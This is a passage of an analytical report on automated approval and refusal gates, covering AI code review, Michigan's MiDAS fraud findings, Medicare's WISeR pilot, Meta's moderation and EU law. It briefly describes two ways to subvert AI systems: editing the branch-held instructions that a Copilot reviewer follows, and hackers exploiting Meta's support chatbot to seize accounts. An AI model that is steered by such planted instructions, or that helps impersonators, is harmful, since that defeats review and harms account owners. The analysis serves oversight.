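The tenfold differences are between AI-written and human-written code. Intercom attributes them to code "reviewed and approved through our automated pipeline", but its other figures make that unlikely. Agents drive over 93% of its changes, and AI approves only about 19%. Even if agents had written every change that AI approved, people would have approved roughly four fifths of the agents' work. Unless the shares were very different when Intercom measured the revert rates, most of the AI-written code in the comparison had a human reviewer.

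The figures also don't establish that AI writes safer code. Engineers who use agents for nearly everything may write code by hand only when the work is unusually difficult or urgent, and such changes would probably cause more reverts whether a person or an agent wrote them.

Customer.io, a marketing-software company, also reports no production incidents, in its case after 500 AI-approved changes (Bates, *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*). By the same calculation as for Vercel, the true incident rate could still be as high as 0.8%. Several clean records are more reassuring than one, but companies whose pilots went badly have less reason to write about them.

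At Ona, which sells coding agents, AI approves a change only if it meets six fixed criteria, including fewer than 1,000 changed lines and no changes to login logic, and a person always clicks the merge button (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*). Stark attributes the faster merges to engineers still thinking about their change when the approval arrives, which suggests that the person who merges a change is usually the engineer who wrote it. In that case, the click identifies who is responsible but doesn't add a second reader.

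Ona considered letting its agent approve changes partly because engineers accepted 88% of its review comments. That figure shows that the problems the agent raised were usually worth fixing, but it doesn't cover the problems the agent missed, which are what matter once its approval counts. Stark reports large gains in speed but no revert rate.

### Harm that does not cause a revert

Reverts are easy to count and usually mean that something went wrong, so companies have good reasons to track them, but they are an imperfect measure of harm. The revert rate misses bugs that engineers fix with a second change. Adams and colleagues note that some reverts are only precautions, and that engineers may repair a fault without recording an incident.

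Someone also has to notice the problem before reverting the change, so without reviewers the revert rate could fall simply because fewer people are looking.

Security flaws are especially easy to miss this way, because the program can keep working normally until an attacker finds one. TechInformed's *Anthropic adds Code Review to Claude Code for enterprises* cites a 2025 test by the security company Veracode in which 45% of AI-written code samples failed security checks. Veracode sells tools that look for such flaws, and models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is a poor guide to current code. It still illustrates how code can work and be unsafe.

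Other damage builds up slowly. Reviewers learn how a system works by reading their colleagues' changes, and Adams and colleagues warn that expanding automation may weaken this learning. Claude now writes about 90% of Claude Code, and according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team says nobody has a complete mental picture of the codebase. If that makes a future outage harder to repair, the harm will not appear in the revert rate of any particular change.

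The Claude Code team tries to minimise human review time without raising reverts or incidents, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that merged changes more than doubled between June and September, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. A lower revert rate does not mean fewer faults when volume grows this quickly. If merges had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total. A team that cuts review until reverts rise may also miss other kinds of harm that reviewers would have caught.

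A second review can find problems that never lead to a revert. In paddo's own logs, another model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found what paddo considered a serious bug in 29. One developer's logs can't establish a general rate, especially if paddo requested second reviews mainly for difficult changes. But they suggest that a change can pass one AI review and still contain faults worth fixing before the merge.

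### Why vendors kept AI review advisory

GitHub argued in 2025 that developers "will always own the merge button", mainly because a company needs someone to answer for the code it ships. GitHub also thought that models were poor at weighing architectural trade-offs and could not replace the mentoring that happens in reviews. Anthropic took the same position when it launched its review product. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approval as "still a human call", although the product already made substantive comments on 54% of Anthropic's own code changes, compared with 16% for human reviewers.

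Both companies have since introduced AI approvals. An older version of GitHub's *Using Copilot code review* said that Copilot "always" leaves a comment instead of an approval. Since September 2026, GitHub has let administrators turn on approvals that count, so its current documentation says that Copilot leaves a comment "by default". On 23 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced that Claude can approve changes that a team's policy allows. KIberblick's *Claude Ship* (2026) adds that a file of rules stored with the code determines who still has to agree. The approving agent is in beta and is separate from Anthropic's original review product, which remains advisory.

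Technical failures are another reason to keep a reviewer advisory unless the customer has prepared for it to decide. Anthropic's reviews can fail, time out or stop when a company reaches its monthly spending limit. Anthropic never lets a failed review block a merge, which works well when the output is only advice. But a customer who builds a gate from the count of serious findings has to block the merge when that count is missing. Otherwise a change could merge because its review never finished.

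GitHub Copilot takes its custom review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. Anyone proposing a change can therefore also edit the instructions for reviewing it. When Copilot only comments, a human reviewer can notice the edit and discount the review. If Copilot's approval is the only one required, an administrator should at least stop it from approving changes to the instruction files.

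## Gates on benefits, insurance, credit and product launches

Engineers can usually revert a bad merge, but mistakes about people's income or medical treatment are harder to undo. An agency that wrongly pays a claim may recover some of the money later, but someone wrongly refused may fall behind on rent or go without treatment before anyone reopens the file.

An organisation can limit the more harmful kind of error by automating only one outcome. Suppose the 100,000 items that reach the invented gate used earlier are benefit claims, 1% of them bad, and the people who review its decisions let 30% of its mistakes stand but never overturn a correct one:

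| Outcome that takes effect automatically | Claims people review | False passes | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 2,780 | 200 | 594 |
| Refusals | 97,220 | 60 | 1,980 |

Automating approvals instead of refusals lets through 140 more bad claims but avoids wrongly blocking 1,386 legitimate claimants. That is the better choice unless wrongly passing a claim does about ten times as much harm as wrongly blocking one. It also leaves human reviewers with far fewer claims to read, so they could spend longer on each.

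### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, a Michigan computer system called MiDAS found people who had claimed unemployment benefits guilty of fraud and penalised them, with no person deciding the case. MiDAS applied programmed rules, not a trained model. According to Government Technology, it also judged cases from as far back as 2007.

Some of the errors arose because people claimed unemployment benefits by the week, but employers reported wages by the quarter. Suppose someone claimed benefits for the first eight weeks of a quarter, then found a job and earned $1,300 a week for the other five. The employer would report $6,500. Spread evenly over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so the person would appear to have worked while claiming benefits.

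A mismatch alone does not establish fraud, which requires intent. In Cahoo v. SAS Analytics (2019), a US federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of what happened next. MiDAS sent an online questionnaire and automatically found fraud if the person did not answer within ten days. Many of these people no longer used their benefits accounts and never saw the questions. The state then demanded the benefits back, with penalties of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

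Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) describes a claimant whose $614 tax refund the state intercepted in 2017. Years later, the state was still taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks towards a supposed debt of almost $2,600, although she said it had cleared her of fraud.

The state later reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The results are in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

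| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

Associated Press (2017) had earlier reported a higher, often-quoted error rate of 93% for the automatic findings, when the state had reviewed only 22,427 cases.

Some people still owed money after a reversal. In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, it found that they had not earned the reported wages in the weeks they claimed for. MiDAS may therefore have been much better at detecting overpayments than fraud, but the fraud findings triggered the penalties.

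The error rate was about half as high when an investigator was involved, but the table doesn't show whether the investigator's check was the reason. The review covered only accusations that ended in a penalty, so it left out everyone an investigator had cleared. Suppose 85% of the accusations that reached investigators were also wrong, and investigators upheld every correct one. They must then have cleared about six out of seven wrongly accused people to bring the share of wrong accusations down to 44%. But if they cleared nobody, the whole difference must come from the computer having sent them stronger cases. The agency did not report how many people investigators cleared, so its figures fit either a careful check or no real check.

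Appeals caught few of these mistakes. People had resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the same period through appeals, about 7% of the total. The state reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed, so anyone who took the lack of an appeal as a sign that a finding was correct would usually have been wrong.

*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) confirms that the state stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Two years later, the state was still refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose findings it had reversed. Staff must now review every accusation of fraud.

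### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has come closer to automating only approvals. In January 2026, it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers treatments the government considers vulnerable to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators.

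Doctors in traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, had rarely needed permission before treating someone. In the pilot states, they can now either request approval in advance (*prior authorisation*) or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it. In each state, one private technology company carries out both kinds of review.

Software can approve a request by itself but can't refuse one. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, from the agency that runs Medicare, gives "auto-approvals" wherever possible as the aim and requires a human clinician to review every refusal. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. In practice, a request can end in four ways:

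| Result | Who has to review it | What the doctor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nobody | Treat the patient within 120 days |
| Refusal | A licensed clinician | Resubmit, or treat the patient and appeal once Medicare denies the claim |
| Dismissal because details are missing or invalid | Nobody checks medical need | Correct the details and submit a new request |
| No answer | Nobody | Keep waiting, or treat the patient without knowing whether Medicare will pay |

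The last two rows limit how much the clinician's review protects patients. A dismissal or a long silence can postpone treatment just as a refusal would, but neither requires a clinician to look at the case.

A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. A formal appeal is much harder to get, because the doctor first has to warn the patient that Medicare is not expected to pay, provide the treatment anyway, submit a claim and wait for Medicare to deny it. If the patient can't risk having to pay, the case may never reach an appeal.

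The company's answer also binds Medicare's payment contractors, which deny any claim that follows a refusal. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the US Congress's audit office, describes this rule. The GAO ruled that CMS should have sent Congress the notice launching the pilot before the notice took effect, partly because the changes could affect which claims Medicare pays.

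### Paying the reviewers for refusals

The companies earn money only when a refusal prevents a payment. For each qualifying refusal, CMS pays

0.25 × B × (1 − d) × q

where B is what Medicare typically spends on the treatment in that area, d is the share of such claims that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, and q is a quality multiplier. If B is $1,000 and d is 10%, a refusal earns the company $225. An approval earns nothing.

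The quality multiplier is meant to discourage wrong decisions, but it can only be 100%, 95% or 90%, so the worst score would reduce the $225 to $202.50. Because the multiplier applies to all of a company's payments, a company that refuses many requests has more to lose. But a company that dropped from the best score to the worst could still make up the difference by increasing its paid refusals by about 11%.

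CMS has stronger deterrents. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company gets nothing for a refusal that a resubmission or an appeal overturns, and must repay any money it has already received for it. The company also pays for the review of resubmissions. CMS audits decisions and can remove a company from the pilot for poor performance. The repayment rule works well if doctors challenge most wrong refusals. If they give up, the company keeps its payment, and only an audit is likely to find the mistake.

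The clinicians who review the refusals work with the company that profits from them, so they are not independent reviewers. They have professional duties and may well resist pressure to uphold refusals. But if they see the software's recommendation before forming their own view, they may also defer to it, as people did in several of the experiments described earlier.

CMS also lets doctors skip the reviews if they made at least ten requests in an assessment period and had at least 90% of them approved. The exemption is due to start in July 2026 and lasts at least a year, during which the company can demand records for no more than ten claims. Like Meta's entry rules for RADAR, the exemption relies on trusting the source. Ten requests give only a rough idea of whom to trust, since a doctor whose requests deserved approval 80% of the time would have a 38% chance of getting at least nine of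 the ten approved.

### What has happened in the pilot so far

The first months went badly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. By 6 February, the New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters when CMS wrote to it later that month. In an April survey of 16 Washington State hospitals, hospitals said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for treatments they used to complete in about two.

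EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained the letters and other records by suing CMS. The records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix in Washington State, refused more than it approved. CMS questioned Virtix's pattern of refusals. The high refusal rate doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, because CMS chose these treatments for suspected overuse, and EFF gives no figures on errors.

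The Ohio company, Innovaccer, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished. It said it would approve every request automatically until the software worked. Approving everything is probably the safer default for patients when a gate has to start before it is ready, though Medicare might pay for some unnecessary treatment. But an automatic approval does little for a patient until the doctor receives it, and Ohio doctors still complained of long waits. One had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that Medicare issues for each request.

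The best evidence on the pilot's overall effect comes from comparing treatment rates in the six states with trends elsewhere. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that in the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer of the steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) adds that use of untargeted treatments did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop.

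The effect on Medicare patients may have been larger. Levin-Scherz points out that the data were not restricted to people in Medicare. If half of the injections went to patients outside the pilot, and the pilot did not affect them, a 15% overall drop would mean a 30% drop among patients in the pilot.

The researchers do not know whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. Some patients may only have had to wait, which would fit the finding that the gap between the pilot states and the rest of the country narrowed after the first three months. The drop also includes treatments that doctors never requested because of the extra paperwork. No clinician reviews a request that a doctor never makes, so the rule on refusals can't protect those patients.

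The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of AI, because human reviewers applying the same rules might have reduced treatment just as much. To find out whether the software makes good decisions, CMS would need independent clinicians to reassess a random sample of requests without seeing the original decisions.

The pilot was still running in early December 2026. In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against repealing it. The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December, so Congress may soon vote on the pilot again.

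### California's stricter rule on delays

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies a similar principle to state-regulated health insurers. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant clinical issues must make that decision. An insurer's software must also consider the patient's medical history and circumstances, and can't base its output only on data about groups of patients.

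The California law's most useful difference from WISeR is the word "delay". An insurer could not defend software that put a request on hold for medical reasons by arguing that the software had not refused it. The law does less about an unintended backlog, such as letters that never went out, because no software has made a medical judgment in that case. Other rules on response times have to cover those delays.

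Neither rule guarantees a careful review, since the clinician may still follow the software.

### Meta's product risk reviews

Automatic approval is safer for benefits and treatment than for product launches. A team whose new feature is wrongly delayed loses time and has good reason to complain. But if the company wrongly approves a feature that exposes private messages or puts strangers in touch with children, withdrawing it won't undo the harm to users, who had no part in the review and could not have objected.

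NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews that assess whether product changes could harm users or their privacy. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex issues. NPR also reported that, in internal documents, Meta discussed automation in more sensitive areas, including risks to young people.

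Meta's reply and the 90% figure can both be true, since most changes to a large product may be minor. But a person or system has to decide which launches are low-risk, and that decision is itself a gate. Suppose 100 risky launches a year go through the process, and the sorting step wrongly labels 5% of them as low-risk. Five would then go ahead without human review, even if people handled the other 95 perfectly.

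The questionnaire makes this harder, because the team that wants to launch is also the one filling it in. The team might leave out a risk it did not think of, which a reviewer who knew the product could ask about. Fixed rules could help, for instance by sending every feature that involves children to a human reviewer, whatever the team answered. Vercel does this for code with its list of protected files.

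In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automated checks had reduced the need for manual reviews. That suggests the company considered the new process a success, but the job cuts do not show how many harmful launches the process lets through. Meta could measure that by sending a random share of the launches labelled low-risk to experienced reviewers.

### When a score becomes a decision in law

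The law on automated decisions has to distinguish decisions from advice. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies can make such decisions if they need to for a contract, if a law permits it or if the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

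The SCHUFA ruling described earlier makes it harder for a lender to avoid Article 22 by buying scores from another company and having an employee issue the refusals. Under the ruling, a score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

The court worried that splitting the work between two companies would leave applicants unprotected, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision. By treating the score itself as a decision, the court made SCHUFA answerable too.

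"Draws strongly" is an imprecise threshold. A bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score probably meets it, but one that weighs the score against income and savings, and often lends to people with low scores, may not. A company that sells scores therefore can't tell from its model alone whether Article 22 applies to it. It would also need to know how often its customers depart from the scores, and why.

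Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, override their output and stop them. High-risk systems include many of those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The article also requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, though, since Vicente and Matute's general warning made no significant difference to errors when they repeated their experiment.

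Article 14 does not generally require a person to decide each case, so a bank could comply with it and still use a model's output as the gate. The act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for systems of this kind to December 2027 at the latest.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction on automated decisions with a narrower one, which mainly covers decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For significant decisions based on other data, organisations can generally let a system decide alone if they tell people about the decision and let them comment, get a human to intervene and contest the outcome.

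A British lender can therefore refuse loans automatically and have a person review only the refusals that applicants challenge. This saves a lot of work and may suit decisions that the lender can quickly correct. But it relies on applicants to challenge mistakes, and in Michigan, where the stakes were often higher than a refused loan, people appealed only about one in fourteen fraud findings.

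## Gates on posts and accounts, and appeals against them

Social media platforms also rely on the people affected to challenge mistakes, but they make far more decisions than any lender. In *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million moderation decisions by eight very large platforms in Europe. They found that the platforms enforced the vast majority automatically and applied them uniformly across the region, so one mistake can hide a post in every country at once. When a person does review a decision, it is often because the user appealed after it took effect.

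### From detection to removal

Suppose a shopkeeper advertises second-hand phones at unusually low prices. The platform's software compares the post with banks of banned images, like the one that held the Colombian cartoon, and finds no match. A model then estimates how likely the advert is to be a scam. An invented platform might act on that estimate as follows:

| Estimated chance of a scam | What the platform does |
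|---|---|
| Below 50% | Leaves the post up |
| 50–80% | Shows it to fewer people |
| 80–95% | Sends it to a reviewer |
| Above 95% | Removes it at once |

Reducing a post's reach partly blocks it, and a shopkeeper whose post about phones is limited this way may think people aren't interested in the phones. A person may not see a post sent for review, because the reviewer can be another language model.

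A removal often also counts against the account, and the platform may close it after several. Platforms also close or lock accounts for suspicious behaviour, even if no post breaks a rule. Meta (2026) describes an AI system that stopped the theft of an account after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which looked harmless alone. But an owner who replaces a lost phone while travelling might do the same three things, so a system like this can also lock out the owner.

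### What a user gets back

A platform that hides a post can keep a copy and later restore the text and comments in full. The author loses only the readers it would have had while it was hidden. That loss hardly matters for a holiday photo, but it can matter a great deal for a post about an event already under way.

On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, during a national day of action. Legum (2026) reports in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that the account was offline for about 90 minutes, and that the organisers could not post again until after 5 p.m., three and a half hours after the suspension. Meta apologised and restored the account, but the organisers had lost the audience they would have had at the height of the protests.

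Ten days later, Meta suspended an Instagram page that Angie Nixon, a Senate candidate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. Her campaign was posting from a rally at the time, and election day was a week away. Carbonaro (2026) reported in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* that the page was back online early the next morning. The suspension notice had given Nixon until 25 April 2027 to appeal, almost six months after the vote. Meta could have restored the page at any time in those months, but doing so would have helped the campaign mostly in the week before the vote.

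A closed account can be harder to repair than either of these. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple in Portugal who ran an English-teaching business through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud. A week after the couple appealed, it replied that it would permanently delete all their information. Once a platform has deleted the data, a successful appeal can at best give the owner an empty account. Even if the platform keeps everything, a business that can't reach its customers for months may lose them.

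### Meta's move from reviewers to models

Meta said in March 2026 that it would introduce more advanced AI enforcement "over the next few years", using each system only once it consistently did better than existing methods. It also planned to rely less on outside contractors. In an early test, Meta said, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also said the systems worked in the languages of 98% of people online, while its earlier coverage was about 80 languages. It did not say how large the tests were or who decided what counted as a mistake.

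The change came faster than that timetable suggests. The Financial Times reported that by June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests (cited in Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). For some types of violation, Meta wanted to automate at least 90% by the end of the year.

Meta's main evidence that this is an improvement is its statement that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people "on average" and found 10% more violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta had given the same two figures in July, so either the results had hardly changed by November or the company was still citing the older tests.

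Readers can't work out from a relative figure how many mistakes remain. Thirteen per cent fewer could mean 87 mistakes instead of 100, or 87,000 instead of 100,000. If Meta means fewer mistakes per decision, making 15% more decisions would leave the total about as high as before. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* that people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter, and that it removed less than 1%. If that came to a billion removals and 99% of them were right, 10 million would still be wrong.

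The 13% is also much smaller than the 60% from March. If the average includes sexual solicitation and the improvement there has lasted, the new systems must do less well on other kinds of content, and could be worse than people on some of them.

In November, Meta staff told the Guardian that the company's automated tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and take down legitimate posts. They also described "skeleton teams", but summaries of the Guardian's article disagree about the size of the cuts. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says some teams lost half or two thirds of their people, while Harrison Dupré says they kept half or two thirds. These employees probably hear mostly about cases that went wrong, so their accounts can't establish an error rate. But they also said that users now find it harder to get a mistake fixed,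 and a test that compares individual decisions would not measure that.

Meta acknowledged several wrongful restrictions that autumn:

| Who was affected | What happened | How Meta explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law | Instagram suspended their accounts in September | It disabled them by mistake |
| The campaign of Brazil's President Lula | Meta's systems restricted its accounts before the October runoff | Technical errors |
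| No Kings | Instagram suspended its account | An automated system reacted to unusual activity |
| Angie Nixon's campaign | Instagram suspended one of its pages overnight | An error in its systems |

Legum was collecting errors that affected critics of Trump, so his cases can't show whether Meta's systems affected them more often than other people. In Brazil, the electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors differed between the two candidates, which it thought undermined Meta's technical explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign, which lost the runoff, also complained of unfair treatment. A faulty filter can easily affect one campaign more than another without anyone intending it, but a court trying to protect an election has reason to care about unequal errors whatever their cause.

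These cases are also a poor test of the 13% claim. Meta eventually said that its network security systems had suspended No Kings after detecting an automated tool that was reading profiles and posts in intense bursts. That judgment was about behaviour and may not have involved a language model. When the New York Times asked about five wrongly banned accounts, including the Portuguese couple's, Meta replied that its older tools had banned all of them. The new systems could therefore be better than human reviewers while the older ones keep making serious mistakes. Outsiders have to rely on Meta to say which system made each decision.

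Even Meta seems to have had trouble explaining the No Kings suspension. A spokesperson first blamed frequent posting, sharing or commenting, and No Kings answered that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. A day later, Meta gave the explanation about a tool that reads posts. If the company took a day to work out what the evidence against an account was, an ordinary user would have little hope of rebutting it.

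### How fewer mistakes can do more harm

Suppose human reviewers make a million decisions, 900,000 of them about posts in English, and get 1% wrong in every language. An AI system replaces them and gets 0.7% wrong in English but 2.4% in other languages:

| | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| English (900,000 decisions) | 9,000 | 6,300 |
| Other languages (100,000 decisions) | 1,000 | 2,400 |
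| All | 10,000 | 8,700 |

The AI system makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but people who post in other languages face more than twice as many as before, so Meta's average and its employees' complaints could both be accurate.

The total harm from mistakes can also rise while their number falls, if more of them are serious. Suppose the reviewers' 10,000 mistakes were 100 closed accounts and 9,900 hidden posts, and the AI system's 8,700 mistakes are 300 closed accounts and 8,400 hidden posts. If a wrongly hidden post counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongly closed account as 50, total harm rises 57%, from 14,900 units to 23,400.

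Minor errors can add up to a serious one when they keep affecting the same person. If a platform closes an account after three removals in a year, a user who posts 500 harmless items that year has a 1.4% chance of losing the account, assuming each item has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongful removal. Someone who often posts about breast cancer might set off a nudity filter more often. At 1% per post, the chance of losing the account is 88%, unless appeals clear some of the removals first.

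A filter that treats sudden bursts of activity as suspicious is most likely to wrongly flag a campaign or protest group when the group is busiest, which is also when a suspension does the most harm.

Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The count may have grown partly because more people learned where to report a takedown, and some of the takedowns may have been justified. The increase is still a reason to want Meta's error rates broken down by language and type of penalty, to show whether errors are concentrated as they are in these hypothetical examples.

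### Who appeals, and who decides

An appeal can't correct a mistake the user never notices, and many users won't contest the loss of a single post. People who have lost a business or years of photographs are much more likely to appeal. Appeals therefore tend to bring the more serious mistakes to review but leave most of the small ones in place, including any that later count towards closing an account.

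How quickly a user gets an account back may also depend on public attention. No Kings waited hours, and Nixon's page was back by morning. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates Juneteenth in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. Constantin reports that she sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta's staff, without success until the New York Times intervened. An organisation that corrects mistakes mainly when they become news will leave most of them uncorrected, but journalists picked up all of these cases, so they are weak evidence of how long users usually wait.

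In March, Meta promised that people would keep "a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts. That wording doesn't guarantee that a person will review every appeal, and Constantin describes the Portuguese couple's appeal as automated. More than 60,000 people have petitioned Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

A second model is a weak check if it works from the same material as the first, since leading models tend to share errors. New information helps more. Rodney could have explained that hackers had taken over her accounts, and a model might have been able to check the accounts' login records. But Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the European Commission has preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems don't appear to let users add explanations or evidence. If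 so, even a careful human reviewer would often have no more information than the first model had.

Automating account recovery also creates a new gate, which can let the wrong people through. Meta's support assistant can reset passwords for locked-out owners, but people impersonating them can use it too. In May, hackers exploited Meta's AI support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

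The *overturn rate* is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer reverses. Suppose e is the share of all decisions that are wrong, a is the share of wrongly treated users who appeal, a′ is the share of correctly treated users who appeal, and c is the share of appealed mistakes that the reviewer corrects. If reviewers never reverse a correct decision,

overturn rate = (e × a × c) / (e × a + (1 − e) × a′)

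The error rate e is only one of four quantities in the formula. Two invented platforms, each with 10,000 removals, show how much the others matter:

| Platform and reviewer | Wrong removals | Appeals against wrong removals | Appeals against correct removals | Overturned | Overturn rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, people decide appeals | 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 300 | 62.5% | 10% |
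| A, a second model decides | 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 120 | 25% | 10% |
| B, people decide appeals | 2,000 | 600 | 1,600 | 600 | 27% | 20% |

When people decide the appeals on both platforms, B makes twice as many mistakes as A but has less than half A's overturn rate, because B also receives many hopeless appeals. If A replaces its human reviewers with a model that repeats 60% of the gate's mistakes, its overturn rate falls from 62.5% to 25%. The gate is as inaccurate as before and 180 more wrongful removals stand, but A could present the lower rate as evidence of better moderation.

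In the EU, users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The 30% applies only to appealed decisions. To estimate how many of all its decisions were wrong, including those nobody appealed, a platform would have to check a random sample of them.

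Independent bodies overturn more, partly because of which cases reach them. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, hears disputes about six platforms, including disputes over suspended accounts (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It overturned more than three quarters of the platforms' decisions between November 2024 and August 2025, according to its first report. That total includes cases that the user won because the platform never sent the disputed content, as Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains. Together, all such bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025.

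Those default wins can raise the overturn rate a great deal. If a platform sent nothing in 50 of 100 cases and lost 26 of the other 50, the overall overturn rate would be 76%, but the rate among cases where somebody examined the content would be 52%. The defaults show that the platform didn't cooperate, but not whether its original decisions were right.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms remove posts and close accounts automatically, but it limits automation on appeal. In the text released by the Council of the European Union, Article 17 requires a platform to give its reasons by the day a restriction begins. The platform must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. The duty also covers reduced reach, so a shopkeeper whose advert is shown to fewer people should be told why.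 The duty does not apply to deceptive bulk advertising, or if the platform has no contact details for the user.

Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, and the platform must reverse an unjustified decision without undue delay. Platforms may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. This rule protects more people than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it covers a complaint about a single hidden post as well as decisions with serious effects. Micro and small companies are largely exempt.

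"Supervise" can be interpreted in different ways. Having one employee approve a model's answers to hundreds of complaints an hour might count as supervision on paper, but under the test that British regulators apply to other automated decisions, that employee decides nothing. A user would also find it hard to learn what the employee did.

A user can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whether or not the platform's own complaint system has dealt with it. The user pays little or nothing, and if the platform loses, it pays the body's fees. The Portuguese couple could presumably have done this, although Meta told them they could not request another review. But the body's ruling does not bind the platform and may take 90 days, or 180 in very complex disputes, which is too slow for a campaign in its last week.

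The European Commission issued its preliminary finding on Meta's appeals in October 2025, according to the EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). After a preliminary finding, the company can respond before the Commission decides whether the company broke the law.

The act also requires platforms to file their reasons in a public database. Over a recent 180-day period, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* received about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms, which described 43% of their decisions as fully automated. Maynard found that one service, Google Shopping, files the large majority of the statements, nearly all of them about product listings, so the 43% is not a reliable guide to the rate for social media. Papaevangelou and Votta's finding for eight very large platforms is a better guide,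 although it dates from 2025, before Meta's latest systems.

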